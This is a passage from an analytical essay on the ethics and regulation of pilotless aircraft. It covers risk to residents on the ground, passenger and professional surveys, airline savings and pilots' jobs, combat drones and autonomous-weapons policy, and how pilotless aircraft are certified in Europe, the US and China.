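People on the ground don't get cheaper fares in return for the risk, and they cannot refuse it. The El Al freighter that hit apartment blocks in Amsterdam killed about ten times as many people on the ground as were aboard. Residents benefit from air freight in general, and they already live with some risk from aircraft with pilots. Replacing crews with software would put them in greater danger only if aircraft flown by software crashed more often, and in that case cheaper fares for strangers would be a poor justification. Residents could reasonably ask for routes over water, or for a law that compensates them without proof of fault.

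They also bear the risk that the safety estimate is wrong. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) points out that for a non-expert this possibility may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose engineers calculate one crash per billion flight hours, but there is a 1 percent chance that they have overlooked something and the true rate is one per 100,000. A resident should then expect about one crash per 10 million hours, 100 times the calculated rate.

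### What passengers say

*Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), a study from Kingston University London, surveyed 312 passengers. Only 23 percent said they would "definitely" or "probably" board a pilotless aircraft, and 61 percent said they were unlikely or very unlikely to. When asked whether they would consider it if such aircraft had a better safety record than human-operated ones, 47 percent said they were likely to fly and 31 percent said they were highly likely to.

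The researchers recruited online and through social media, and 93 percent of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, so neither figure describes passengers in general. The gap between the two answers is more informative, because the same people gave both. It suggests that many of them objected to the lack of a safety record and would change their minds if one existed.

Surveys commissioned by pilots' unions show public unease about flying with fewer pilots or none on board. In *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you*, Ambrosi (2024) cites a survey by his own union, ALPA, in which nearly 80 percent of American adults said remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe. He also cites one by the International Transport Workers' Federation, in which 76 percent of respondents in several countries said they would not feel comfortable without a pilot on board. In an Australian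 poll of 1,022 adults reported by AIPA (2023), another pilots' union, 65 percent said they would feel much less safe with one pilot instead of two or more, and 24 percent said a little less safe. These questions did not measure whether people would refuse to fly, and passengers who feel less safe might still buy tickets.

AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* used a better sample, a probability-based US panel, though it covered air safety in general. In February 2025, Americans had the most confidence in pilots to keep flying safe and the least in federal agencies. Fifty-five percent had at least a moderate amount of confidence in the agencies, down from 62 percent a year earlier. The drop came from Democrats, after a Republican had taken over the presidency. Pilotless airliners would remove the people passengers trust most and make passengers rely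 more heavily on certification by federal agencies.

Older surveys disagree. In a 2017 survey of 8,000 people by the investment bank UBS, 54 percent said they would probably refuse to board a pilotless plane even if the fare were lower. According to Digital Trends, only 17 percent were happy to fly on one, with Americans the most willing (27 percent) and the French and Germans the least (13 percent). Two years later, the engineering-software company ANSYS surveyed more than 22,000 people in 11 markets. Creedy (2019), in *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft*, reports that 70 percent would fly in an autonomous aircraft in their lifetime and 58 percent within ten years. The results of an older Saint Louis University survey of 1,506 people, described in AVweb's *Research*, fall between these, with 44 percent saying they would more likely than not agree to fly without a crew.

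Opinion probably did not change that much in two years. People may think of today's technology when asked about boarding a pilotless plane, but they can imagine a mature technology when asked about the rest of their lives.

### EASA's survey of professionals

People who work in aviation are also unsure about AI. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports EASA's survey of 231 professionals, which closed in January 2024. They read eight hypothetical cases and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The overall average was 4.4, just above the midpoint, with averages of 4.58 for comfort, 4.34 for acceptance and 4.28 for trust.

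| What the AI does in the case | Average of the three ratings |
|---|---|
| Allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 |
| Works in a team with a human | 4.71 |
| Assigns crew members to flights | 4.56 |
| Helps pilots break off a landing | 4.46 |
| Recognises speech in voice communications | 4.43 |
| Assists with maintenance | 4.36 |
| Monitors a pilot's body to judge workload | 4.18 |
| Replaces an air traffic controller's role, with a risk of lost skills | Lowest of the eight |

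EASA reports in its summary that two thirds of respondents rejected at least one case, though its detailed count is 171 of 231, or 74 percent. This figure makes respondents sound more hostile than they were, because each had eight chances to object. If everyone had an independent 16 percent chance of rejecting each case, about 75 percent would reject at least one. People who dislike one use of AI probably dislike others too, so the average rejection rate per case is likely higher than 16 percent, but it could still be well below half.

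The case about lost skills scored only 3.62 for comfort. Respondents were certain that controllers who stopped practising would lose their skills and could not recover the situation by hand if the technology failed. Bainbridge gave the same warning about industrial plants four decades earlier.

Respondents also said who should answer for an AI system that works alongside a person. The organisation that deploys it came first, with 34 percent for responsibility and 39 percent for accountability. The human user came last, with 13 and 6 percent. Pilots' unions hold a similar view, that nobody should take the blame for a system they hardly control.

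None of the eight cases involved a pilotless aircraft. In the closest one, an AI system would be allowed to take over and break off a difficult landing by itself, and acceptance averaged 4.27. The respondents also chose to take part, and about three quarters worked directly with AI, so mechanics or pilots who have never used it might answer differently. Respondents agreed far more about regulation, which at least 80 percent wanted in every case where EASA asked. EASA has said it will conduct a second survey, this time of the general public.

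### Whether unease is a reason

An airline can treat these surveys as a forecast of ticket sales. Alexander Feldman, Boeing's president for Southeast Asia, came close to doing this when he said that the psychological barriers to single-pilot flying were "probably harder than the technological barriers" (Fortune, 2022). On this view, the technology is ready and the public needs time to get used to it.

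Hansson thinks experts too often treat public unease as a failure to understand probability. People may understand that a crash is very unlikely and still object to a company risking one for profit, or to bearing a risk for someone else's benefit. These are moral objections, and a lower accident rate does not fully answer them. He adds that people can be rational without believing that experts are infallible. The public has good grounds for doubt about pilotless aircraft, since they have not flown enough hours for anyone to measure their accident rate.

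Still, unease is a weak reason for a ban. Some of it comes from unfamiliarity, and a government that banned whatever made people uneasy would block useful inventions along with bad ones. Unease would be a stronger reason if it persisted after people knew the facts. In the Kingston survey, 19 percent of respondents were still unlikely or highly unlikely to fly on a pilotless aircraft when told to assume it had a better safety record than human pilots. Airlines could accommodate them by continuing to offer some flights with pilots and telling passengers which ones those are, while letting others fly without pilots.

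An AVweb columnist argued that whether people would want aircraft to fly without pilots matters more than whether aircraft can, but he doubted that the unease about it would last. He recalled how readily the Japanese had accepted cheap sushi made by robots, and asked whether it is an "artifice" to say that aeroplanes are different.

Robot-made sushi and pilotless flights differ in at least two ways. A customer who is wrong about the sushi gets a disappointing lunch and can eat elsewhere the next day, but an airline passenger may not survive the mistake. A plane crash can also kill people on the ground who never chose to fly. The comparison is more convincing as a forecast of demand. Most people in the UBS survey said a cheaper fare would not persuade them to take a pilotless flight, but they were answering a question, not choosing between two tickets. The Kingston passengers ranked cost second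 among the factors that would most influence them, with 156 mentions to 223 for a proven safety record. Once pilotless flights had that record, cheap tickets might well fill them.

### A pilot who shares the danger

Some passengers may want a pilot aboard because the pilot shares their risk of dying in a crash. That risk gives the pilot a personal reason to refuse an unsafe flight, which neither software nor a supervisor on the ground has. One of the 15 pilots questioned in the Kingston study said that "total removal of the pilot removes the conscience of the flight."

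Having a captain who shares the danger matters most before take-off, when safety can conflict with money. Suppose cancelling a flight in bad weather costs an airline $100,000, and a crash would cost it $1 billion. An airline that considered only money would fly if the chance of a crash were below one in 10,000. A captain who accepted that risk on 300 flights a year would have about a 3 percent chance of dying each year, and few would agree to it. Regulation and concern for people's lives keep real airlines from taking risks anywhere near this high, but a captain who can refuse to fly is an extra protection against commercial pressure.

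A pilot's fear of death can improve decisions about whether to fly, but it gives much weaker protection once the aircraft is in the air. It does not supply skill and may even make it harder to think clearly. The crew of Air France 447 had every reason to save themselves, but that did not help them recognise the stall. The Germanwings co-pilot wanted to die, so fear of death did not restrain him.

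Engineers could program the software to block any flight above a fixed level of risk, even if a manager wanted it to leave. But whoever set the limit would be safe on the ground, and the airline could press for a looser one. A regulator could therefore reserve the power to change the limit, and let a named person with no stake in the schedule cancel any flight. These safeguards would replace much of the protection passengers get from a captain's concern for his or her own safety, though they might reassure passengers less than seeing a captain board the same aircraft.

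### How much money airlines would save

The best-known estimate of the savings comes from UBS, which calculated in 2017 that pilotless planes could save airlines up to $35 billion a year (Nusca, 2017). Of this, $31 billion would come from employing fewer highly skilled people, $3 billion from training and $1 billion from fuel. UBS thought fares in the United States could fall by about a tenth.

The $35 billion estimate comes to about $900 for each of the 38.7 million flights that airlines made in 2025, or $9 per passenger on a flight carrying 100. These figures are rough because the estimate is nine years old and pilots' pay varies widely between countries. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* repeats a more recent estimate that airlines could theoretically cut operating costs by 10 to 15 percent through smaller crews and more efficient flying. It warns that the costs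 of certification, cybersecurity, data links and ground-control centres would offset some of the savings. Remote supervisors' wages would reduce the savings further.

Letting one pilot rest while the other flies alone may save airlines very little. In a study for EASA, Zon and Roelen found that most of an airline's operating costs would stay the same, and they could not show that the practice would be as safe as flying with two pilots. Airlines would have to pay for extra training and new systems, such as one to detect a pilot who has fallen ill. To gain from flying long routes without relief pilots, airlines would probably need regulators to let two pilots stay on duty for longer, and Zon and Roelen found no sign that regulators intended to.

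This only slightly weakens the union charge that smaller crews are all about money. Ambrosi writes that the push for fewer pilots, or none, is about "increasing profitability", not safety. The manufacturers presumably expect the duty rules to change eventually, or see the lone pilot as a step towards larger savings. They answer that they will not reduce crews unless flying stays at least as safe. European authorities require this anyway, although EASA's head of communications told Fortune that reducing crews could remove "the last piece of human redundancy from the flight deck".

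A profit motive gives regulators a reason to check safety claims independently, but it does not make an aircraft unsafe. Airlines also make money from reliable engines, and Ambrosi's members have wages to protect. On routes with several competing airlines, most of the saving would probably reach passengers as lower fares. An airline with no competitors could keep the saving, and its passengers would then take any added risk without sharing the gain, which Hansson's rule forbids.

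### Pilots' jobs and the shortage of pilots

Pilots have the most to lose. If one supervisor took charge of ten two-pilot airliners, one job would replace 20. About 70 percent of the pilots in the Kingston study saw pilotless aircraft as a long-term threat to their employment, and 40 percent expected new work, such as supervising flights remotely or checking AI systems. The study included only 15 pilots, so these figures show only what those individuals thought. New jobs are likely, but an airline would save money only if there were fewer of them than the jobs they replaced.

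Supporters of automation sometimes reply that there are too few pilots anyway. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes how a shortage can arise. Airlines offered pilots early retirement when demand collapsed in 2020. When travel recovered the next year, the larger airlines filled their vacancies by hiring from regional airlines, which added to worries about flights to small communities. Regional airlines carried about 14 percent of domestic passengers in 2024 but operated about a third of domestic flights.

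Airlines helped cause that shortage by letting experienced pilots go. They could ease a similar one with better pay and cheaper training, much sooner than anyone could certify a pilotless airliner. Promising such an aircraft too early could make a shortage worse. Young people who expect the job to disappear will be reluctant to spend years and a lot of money on a licence, and airlines would still need them if the software arrived late.

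Where there is a real shortage of pilots, automation would put fewer people out of work. A regulator could also let airlines reduce crews only as fast as pilots retire. Airlines would save less, but they would then bear part of the cost of a change that benefits them.

### Crop-spraying and firefighting

The case for removing the pilot is strongest in work that mainly endangers the pilot. A crop-spraying pilot flies a few metres above a field, usually alone, among trees and power lines. Pilots who drop water on wildfires fly low over steep ground in smoke and turbulence. Regulators already allow drones to do some of this work.

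An unmanned aircraft could crash more often than a piloted one and still kill fewer people. Let d be the average number of deaths aboard in each crash of the piloted aircraft, and g the average number of deaths on the ground in each crash of either. The software breaks even when it crashes k times as often as the pilot:

k = (d + g)/g

If a spraying pilot dies in one crash in five, and one crash in 100 kills somebody on the ground, then k is 0.21/0.01, or 21. The software could crash up to 21 times as often before more people died. Above firefighters at a wildfire, one crash in ten might kill someone on the ground, and k would fall to 3. The calculation leaves out collisions with other aircraft and houses that burn because water landed in the wrong place, so the software has to do the job well, but it does not have to match an airline's accident rate.

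Like Hansson's repairman, a firefighting pilot takes a concentrated risk to protect many others, though the pilot's position is less extreme. If software flew the aircraft, nobody would have to choose between the pilot and the town. The main objection is that these pilots chose the work, and many presumably like it and need the income. That gives them a good claim to retraining, or to the first jobs supervising the new aircraft, but it is hardly a reason to keep sending people on flights that kill some of them when a machine could do the same work.

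### Places that airlines do not serve

Removing the pilot would also save more per seat on small aircraft, which serve the places with the fewest flights. If a pilot costs $150 an hour, two pilots on a 180-seat airliner cost $1.67 per seat per flight hour, while one pilot on a nine-seat aircraft costs $16.67. A route to a small island or an Arctic village that loses money with a pilot might pay for itself without one. Fuel, maintenance and a usable runway would cost as much as before, so some routes would still need a subsidy.

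Freight is the easiest use of pilotless aircraft to justify. If a village has no regular flights, a pilotless aircraft carrying medicine should be compared with no delivery or a long journey by boat, rather than with a two-pilot airliner. The aircraft carries no one who could die in a crash. On a route over empty country, most of the people at risk on the ground are the villagers waiting for the medicine, so the risk and the benefit fall on the same people, as Hansson wants.

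Carrying the villagers themselves is harder to justify. They might accept an aircraft that no regulator would allow between two large cities, because it is better than being cut off. But manufacturers could then use remote communities to collect the flight hours they need, and sell the proven aircraft to everyone else. The villagers would gain slightly but take most of the early risk, much like the workers in Hansson's divided society. To make this fair, the community should be able to refuse the service or stop it later, and the operator should have to keep flying there after more profitable routes open.

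## Combat aircraft without pilots

The case for replacing pilots is even stronger in combat than in crop-spraying, because an enemy is trying to kill them. Combat aircraft carry no passengers, so removing the pilot can leave nobody aboard. But these aircraft are also meant to kill people, and an air force can let software fly one without letting it choose whom to attack.

### Flying the aircraft and choosing the target

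News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. The person who switched it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The weapon need not use AI, and many drones are not autonomous weapons, because a human operator makes all the decisions about force. Either person or machine can do either job:

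| | A person chooses the target | Software chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| **A person flies** | A crew bombs a bridge that its commander picked | A crew drops a weapon that searches an area for hot vehicle engines |
| **Software flies** | An uncrewed fighter flies itself and waits for a person to approve each attack | A drone circles until it detects a radar, then dives into it |

Israel has sold a radar-hunting drone, the Harpy, since the 1990s.

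In practice, letting a combat aircraft fly itself creates pressure to let it attack without human approval. If an enemy jams the data link to an uncrewed fighter, the aircraft must fly itself, and nobody can approve an attack. It could return to base, but an air force that expected jamming in every battle would get little use from an aircraft that turned back each time, and would be tempted to let it attack without approval.

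### Strawser's duty to use uncrewed aircraft

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher and former US Air Force officer, argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that states sometimes have a duty to take the pilot out. He was writing about drones whose weapons a person controls. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve a good end in a way that safer means could not.
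2. A combat mission exposes a pilot to such a risk.
3. On some missions, an uncrewed aircraft would do the job as well and as justly as a piloted one.
4. A state with a just cause must therefore use uncrewed aircraft on those missions.

He compared drones with bomb-disposal robots. An officer with a working robot needs a very good reason to send a soldier to defuse a bomb by hand.

The duty applies only if the third step holds and the cause is just. If a pilot in the cockpit would notice a school bus that a drone's camera misses, the duty no longer applies. In a news article reposted by Innovation Toronto, Strawser said that people must first ask whether the cause is just, as with any military action. He does not permit a state to fight an unjust war with drones.

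The same reasoning applies to software that flies the aircraft while a person controls its weapons. The pilot is just as safe, and the state only has to show that the software flies well enough for the mission.

One objection is that governments will start more wars if their own pilots cannot die. In a passage that *The Morality of Killing* (2012) quotes and disputes, Strawser granted that drones could make it easier for a state to go to war. He replied that the same is true of anything that protects soldiers, including body armour, and that the mere possibility of future unjust wars does not justify endangering a pilot in a just war today.

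The comparison with body armour is hasty, because armour only reduces the risk to the person wearing it, while an empty cockpit removes the risk to the pilot. Suppose a country fights two wars in a generation, and each kills 50 of its pilots and 1,000 other people, for a total of 2,100 deaths. Uncrewed aircraft would save the 100 pilots, but if they led the country into a third war, the total would rise to 3,000. On these invented figures, a 5 percent increase in the number of wars would cancel out the lives saved.

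Some evidence suggests that governments are less restrained when the risk to their own forces is low. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it could continue its air campaign in Libya without approval, partly because there was no serious threat of American casualties. The campaign used piloted aircraft as well as drones, though, so the cause was low risk in general. Fear of casualties also keeps governments out of a few wars they ought to fight, for example to stop a massacre. This objection does not refute Strawser's duty to the pilot, but that duty concerns how to fight a particular war. A legislature deciding whether to buy 1,000 uncrewed fighters also has to consider which wars they will make more likely.

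The other main objection comes from the legal scholar Paul Kahn, who argued in 2002 that soldiers may kill each other because each threatens the other. On his view, a side that runs no risk loses that justification and is doing something closer to policing. Strawser answers that a soldier with a just cause does not owe an aggressor a fair chance, just as a police marksman does not owe one to a gunman. He also argues that many accepted weapons already protect soldiers by keeping them far from the enemy, as Jenkins (2014) reports in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*.

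This reply is convincing about fairness, but it is a weaker answer to a worry Müller describes, that a side able to kill with impunity has fewer reasons not to. Yet impunity can also help civilians, since an operator who is in no danger can watch a suspicious truck for another hour before deciding whether to strike.

### Letting software choose the target

One argument against autonomous weapons is the responsibility gap Sparrow described. Any such gap is harder to close in war than in civil aviation, because bereaved families rarely get an independent investigation and the armed force that holds the data may keep it secret.

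A second argument is that software lacks the judgement to follow the laws of war. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. They must also not attack people who surrender or aircrew who parachute from a stricken aircraft. A camera system might learn to recognise a parachute, but weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder. Software could estimate that a strike on a fuel truck would kill four people in a nearby house, but the truck's importance depends on the commander's plan, which may have changed since the aircraft took off.

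Commanders can make some of these judgements beforehand. They could permit attacks only on incoming missiles, for 20 minutes, over an empty stretch of sea. That is a human judgement of proportion, and probably a sound one. A judgement made beforehand is far less reliable if the aircraft searches a city for six hours, because people will move during that time.

The third argument is that letting machines kill people violates human dignity. Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, being killed by even an accurate machine wrongs the victim, because nobody considered that person's life before ending it. But a bomber crew six miles up does not consider its victims individually either. The argument is strongest against weapons that target particular kinds of people, and it hardly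 applies to software that shoots down a missile.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that machines should be compared with real soldiers. He argues that a machine does not have to fire first to protect itself, does not panic or want revenge, and can record what it did. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians, and fewer than half said civilians deserved dignity and respect.

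People under stress can misread good data, and they can also trust a machine that is wrong. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but frightened crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as a hostile missile. The battery's crew, with little time to check, fired and killed both airmen.

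Arkin argues that if machines obeyed the law better than soldiers, using them would spare civilians. No public evidence shows that they do, least of all against targets that are hard to identify. He has more trouble answering the danger of unlawful orders. Some pilots would refuse to bomb a refugee column, but software will carry out the attack if it was built without a limit against doing so or if its owner has removed that limit.

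### From AlphaDogfight to an F-16

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest called AlphaDogfight. Software from Heron Systems, a small American company, beat seven other teams' programs and then won all five simulated fights against an experienced F-16 pilot. AVweb's columnist noted that the pilot survived longer as the fights went on.

The conditions favoured the software. It received the exact position and speed of its opponent, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from imperfect sensors. The fights were at close range with guns only. The software also made head-on gun attacks that air force training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide. Five wins are also a small sample. A program with only a 55 percent chance of winning each fight would win all five about one time in 20.

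DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The software first flew the aircraft in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, with the two aircraft closing to about 2,000 feet at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A but did not have to take over. DARPA did not say who won. The programme had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so its main success was changing and testing learned software quickly without losing an aircraft.

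### The uncrewed fighters of 2026

The Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside piloted fighters, carry extra weapons and sensors, and take risks in the pilots' place. According to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, General Atomics' FQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's FQ-44 in October. Both won production contracts in June 2026.

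The planned fleet has been growing. In June, the Air Force planned to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long term, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). By September, the Air Force wanted at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026).

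The Air Force ordered these aircraft before choosing the software that will fly them. Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to supply it, and the Air Force plans to pick one main supplier by summer 2027. The government owns a design standard that lets it move software from one aircraft to another. This makes sense commercially, but an aircraft that needs human approval to attack when it is bought might not need it after a software update, and outsiders could not tell the difference by looking at the aircraft.

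### American policy

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Since November 2012, Pentagon directive 3000.09 has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon kept this requirement when it revised the directive in January 2023. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The weapons must also work as intended, stay within a set area, allow people to stop them, and resist enemy manipulation, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's (2026) summary in a letter to the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth.

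The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive's definition leaves room for this disagreement. If an operator approves an attack on "every enemy aircraft in this area", one reader could say that the operator selected the targets and another that the software did.

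On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and correct it "as needed", which does not rule out attacks that nobody approves in advance. Gallego fears that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire. He also suggests that an enemy could trick a badly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, to make that country close its bases to American forces.

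Military planners are already preparing for less human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine approved in April envisages AI that starts actions while humans monitor it, and accepts that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine covers future use.

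In September, Hegseth ordered work towards an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command is still a proposal, but Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials have since set deadlines for the next steps.

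### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. A review conference in 2021 failed to agree on any limits. The next one ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

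About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. After the 2021 failure, Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* noted that campaigners had long suggested that willing countries negotiate elsewhere, as they did over anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would not bind the countries that stayed out, which would probably include those building the most advanced aircraft.

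The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limits on the rest. These rules would probably still let software shoot down missiles and military aircraft under tight restrictions. They also wouldn't restrict whether a person or software flies the aircraft, which is sensible because most of the moral objections are to software choosing targets.

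### What carries over to civil flying

The X-62A is good evidence that a learned component can fly a full-sized jet through violent manoeuvres close to another aircraft. Airline flying is gentler, but it has to be far more reliable. An air force might accept losing one uncrewed fighter in every 100 missions, but at that rate the world's airlines would have had 387,000 crashes in 2025.

Strawser's argument also applies to firefighting and crop-spraying, where the pilot is the main person at risk. It gives almost no support for removing pilots from airliners. If an airliner carries 180 passengers and two pilots, removing the pilots lowers the number of people who could die aboard by about 1 percent. That gain would be lost if the software crashed the aircraft about 1 percent more often than the crew would.

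Letting software fly while people make the most serious decisions is useful in both civil and combat aviation. An airline could let software fly the whole route but have a person decide whether a sick passenger justifies a diversion. Losing the data link is also easier to plan for in civil aviation, because an airliner can acceptably land at the nearest suitable airport, whereas a fighter that turns back has failed in its mission.

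Software that flies an airliner never has to recognise a surrender. The closest it comes to choosing a target is in a forced landing, when the aircraft has no engine power and the software might have to choose between a road with cars on it and a wood where the passengers would probably die. Nobody wants either group to die, and a regulator could debate the priorities in public and publish them before the aircraft entered service. Armed forces can rarely publish their targeting rules in such detail, because an enemy would use them to avoid attack.

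## Who decides, and which aircraft are allowed first

A company that wants to fly a civil aircraft without a pilot needs approval from every country the aircraft flies in, even if its emergency priorities have been published. No country has yet approved an airliner without pilots, but several allow smaller pilotless aircraft to fly, mostly in trials.

### Crossing a border

Under Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, an aircraft may not fly without a pilot over another member state "without special authorization by that State", which can attach conditions. A pilotless freighter flying from Chile to Brazil over Argentina would need permission from Argentina and Brazil as well as from its own regulator. The convention does not cover military aircraft, and each state makes its own rules for flights that stay inside its borders.

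The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that administers the convention, takes "without a pilot" to mean without a pilot on board, so Article 8 also covers aircraft flown from the ground. In 2011 guidance, ICAO judged that only remotely piloted aircraft could share airports and airspace with ordinary traffic in the foreseeable future. Its licensing standards for remote pilots have applied since 2022, and its standards for operating such aircraft internationally were due to apply from November 2026.

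ICAO calls an aircraft autonomous only if no pilot can intervene in the flight, and it left such aircraft out of these standards. Joby's Caravan counts as remotely piloted because a person on the ground could change its instructions. A company whose aircraft had no remote supervisor would have to negotiate with each country separately.

A willing country can allow pilotless flights quickly. EHang's *EH216-S Completes Central Asia’s First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan adopted its first rules for eVTOLs (electric aircraft that take off and land vertically) in June. Two months later, a pilotless eVTOL made by the Chinese company EHang carried the country's transport minister over Astana. Neighbouring countries don't have to accept Kazakhstan's decision, but people in Astana are exposed to any risk its regulator missed. A small regulator may also have to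 rely heavily on the manufacturer's evidence.

### Europe's pause on smaller crews

In 2017 Airbus and Dassault asked EASA to review whether airliners could fly with one pilot, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus expected some of its aircraft to have the necessary technology by 2025. That year, EASA published the study that could not show smaller crews to be as safe as two pilots, and it paused its regulatory work on smaller crews.

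AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) attributes the pause to strong union opposition, though the study's findings would have been reason enough. Before any restart, EASA wants data proving that new cockpit technology improves safety, but it has not set a date or a numerical target for manufacturers to meet.

Aircraft with nobody at the controls come under separate European rules for drones. A drone designed to carry people falls into the strictest category, in which both the aircraft and its operator need certificates.

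### Trials in the United States

The FAA could change its two-pilot rule for airlines after public consultation. Congress can also intervene. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have set up research into single-pilot cargo aircraft, but pilots' unions objected and the final law left the research out.

The FAA has general rules for small drones, but it has approved heavier uncrewed aircraft, including many that spray crops, largely through individual exemptions. It also lets companies fly some new aircraft on real routes before certification, under a programme created by a presidential order in June 2025. The government chose eight projects in March 2026, and AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that they now span 28 states. The helicopter operator Bristow made the programme's first uncrewed flights in Louisiana in late August, using a cargo aircraft made by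 Elroy Air. The FAA has not certified any eVTOL, and nobody bought a ticket to fly on one in 2026.

Rules for the sites where pilotless aircraft would land are also unfinished. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) describes draft FAA standards for vertiports, the landing sites for air taxis. In the draft, the FAA postpones guidance on aircraft with no pilot aboard until it has done more research.

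### EHang in China

China has gone furthest towards carrying paying passengers without a pilot. EHang's EH216-S is a drone with 16 rotors and two seats, and a crew on the ground supervises it. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) has certified the aircraft's design, production and airworthiness. In March 2025 the CAAC gave two operators certificates to carry passengers.

Even with all four certificates, the operators need final approval to sell tickets to the public. Approval for the site in Hefei slipped after a light aircraft crashed in late June, according to *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026), a report in China's National Business Daily. That aircraft had a pilot and no direct connection with EHang, but the accident made regulators more cautious. EHang withdrew its 2026 revenue forecast of 600 million yuan. Regular paid service was still delayed in late November, according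 to the investor article *EHang Aktie* (2026). EHang's press releases nevertheless describe the drone as "commercially operated", which readers could easily take to mean that tickets are on sale to the public.

For now, the operators run what EHang calls internal trial operations in Guangzhou and Hefei. EHang (2026) reports that these had lasted 17 months by August and that a first route between two different points had only just entered trials. EHang must also train ground crews under rules the CAAC issued in May for remote pilots of large drones. In June, it was still waiting for approval to start.

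The record so far is clean but short. EHang (2026) claimed in June that the two operators had completed more than 3,000 flights without an accident. An EHang executive told 闫 (2026), in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*, that the company had made over 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei by September. If none of those 5,000 flights had a serious accident, the serious accident rate is probably below about one in 1,700 flights, whereas airlines have one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights. EHang also cites nearly 100,000 flights, but that total covers the whole EH216 series worldwide. Even if none of them had a serious accident, the same calculation would only put the rate below about one in 33,000.

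### What the machine may decide

The CAAC could be satisfied that the drone works and still restrict what its software may do. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that regulators must define a machine's authority as well as certify its performance. He imagines an air taxi flying into a thunderstorm over a city while its communications are failing and another aircraft is entering its corridor. Even if the software were certified as able to calculate a new route, regulators would still have to decide whether the software, the remote operator or air traffic control may choose it.

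Yi proposes five conditions:

- Authority: the system has permission to make this kind of decision.
- Assurance: evidence supports confidence in it under stated conditions.
- Auditability: investigators can later reconstruct the decision and any handover.
- Adaptability: someone checks whether the permission still holds when the weather, the data or the software changes.
- Answerability: a person or organisation can explain what happened and correct it.

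He would sort decisions into those the software may make alone, those a human must confirm, and emergency decisions that the software makes immediately and people review afterwards. On a pilotless freighter, for example, the software might correct the altitude alone, get the remote supervisor's approval before changing the destination, and dodge another aircraft immediately, with people reviewing that decision later.

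Regulators already do some of this. An aircraft's approved manual limits when its crew may use an automatic landing system, and Joby's remote pilot remained responsible for updating the flight plan. But software would not have a captain's emergency authority unless a regulator granted it, so Yi is right that someone has to put that authority in writing.

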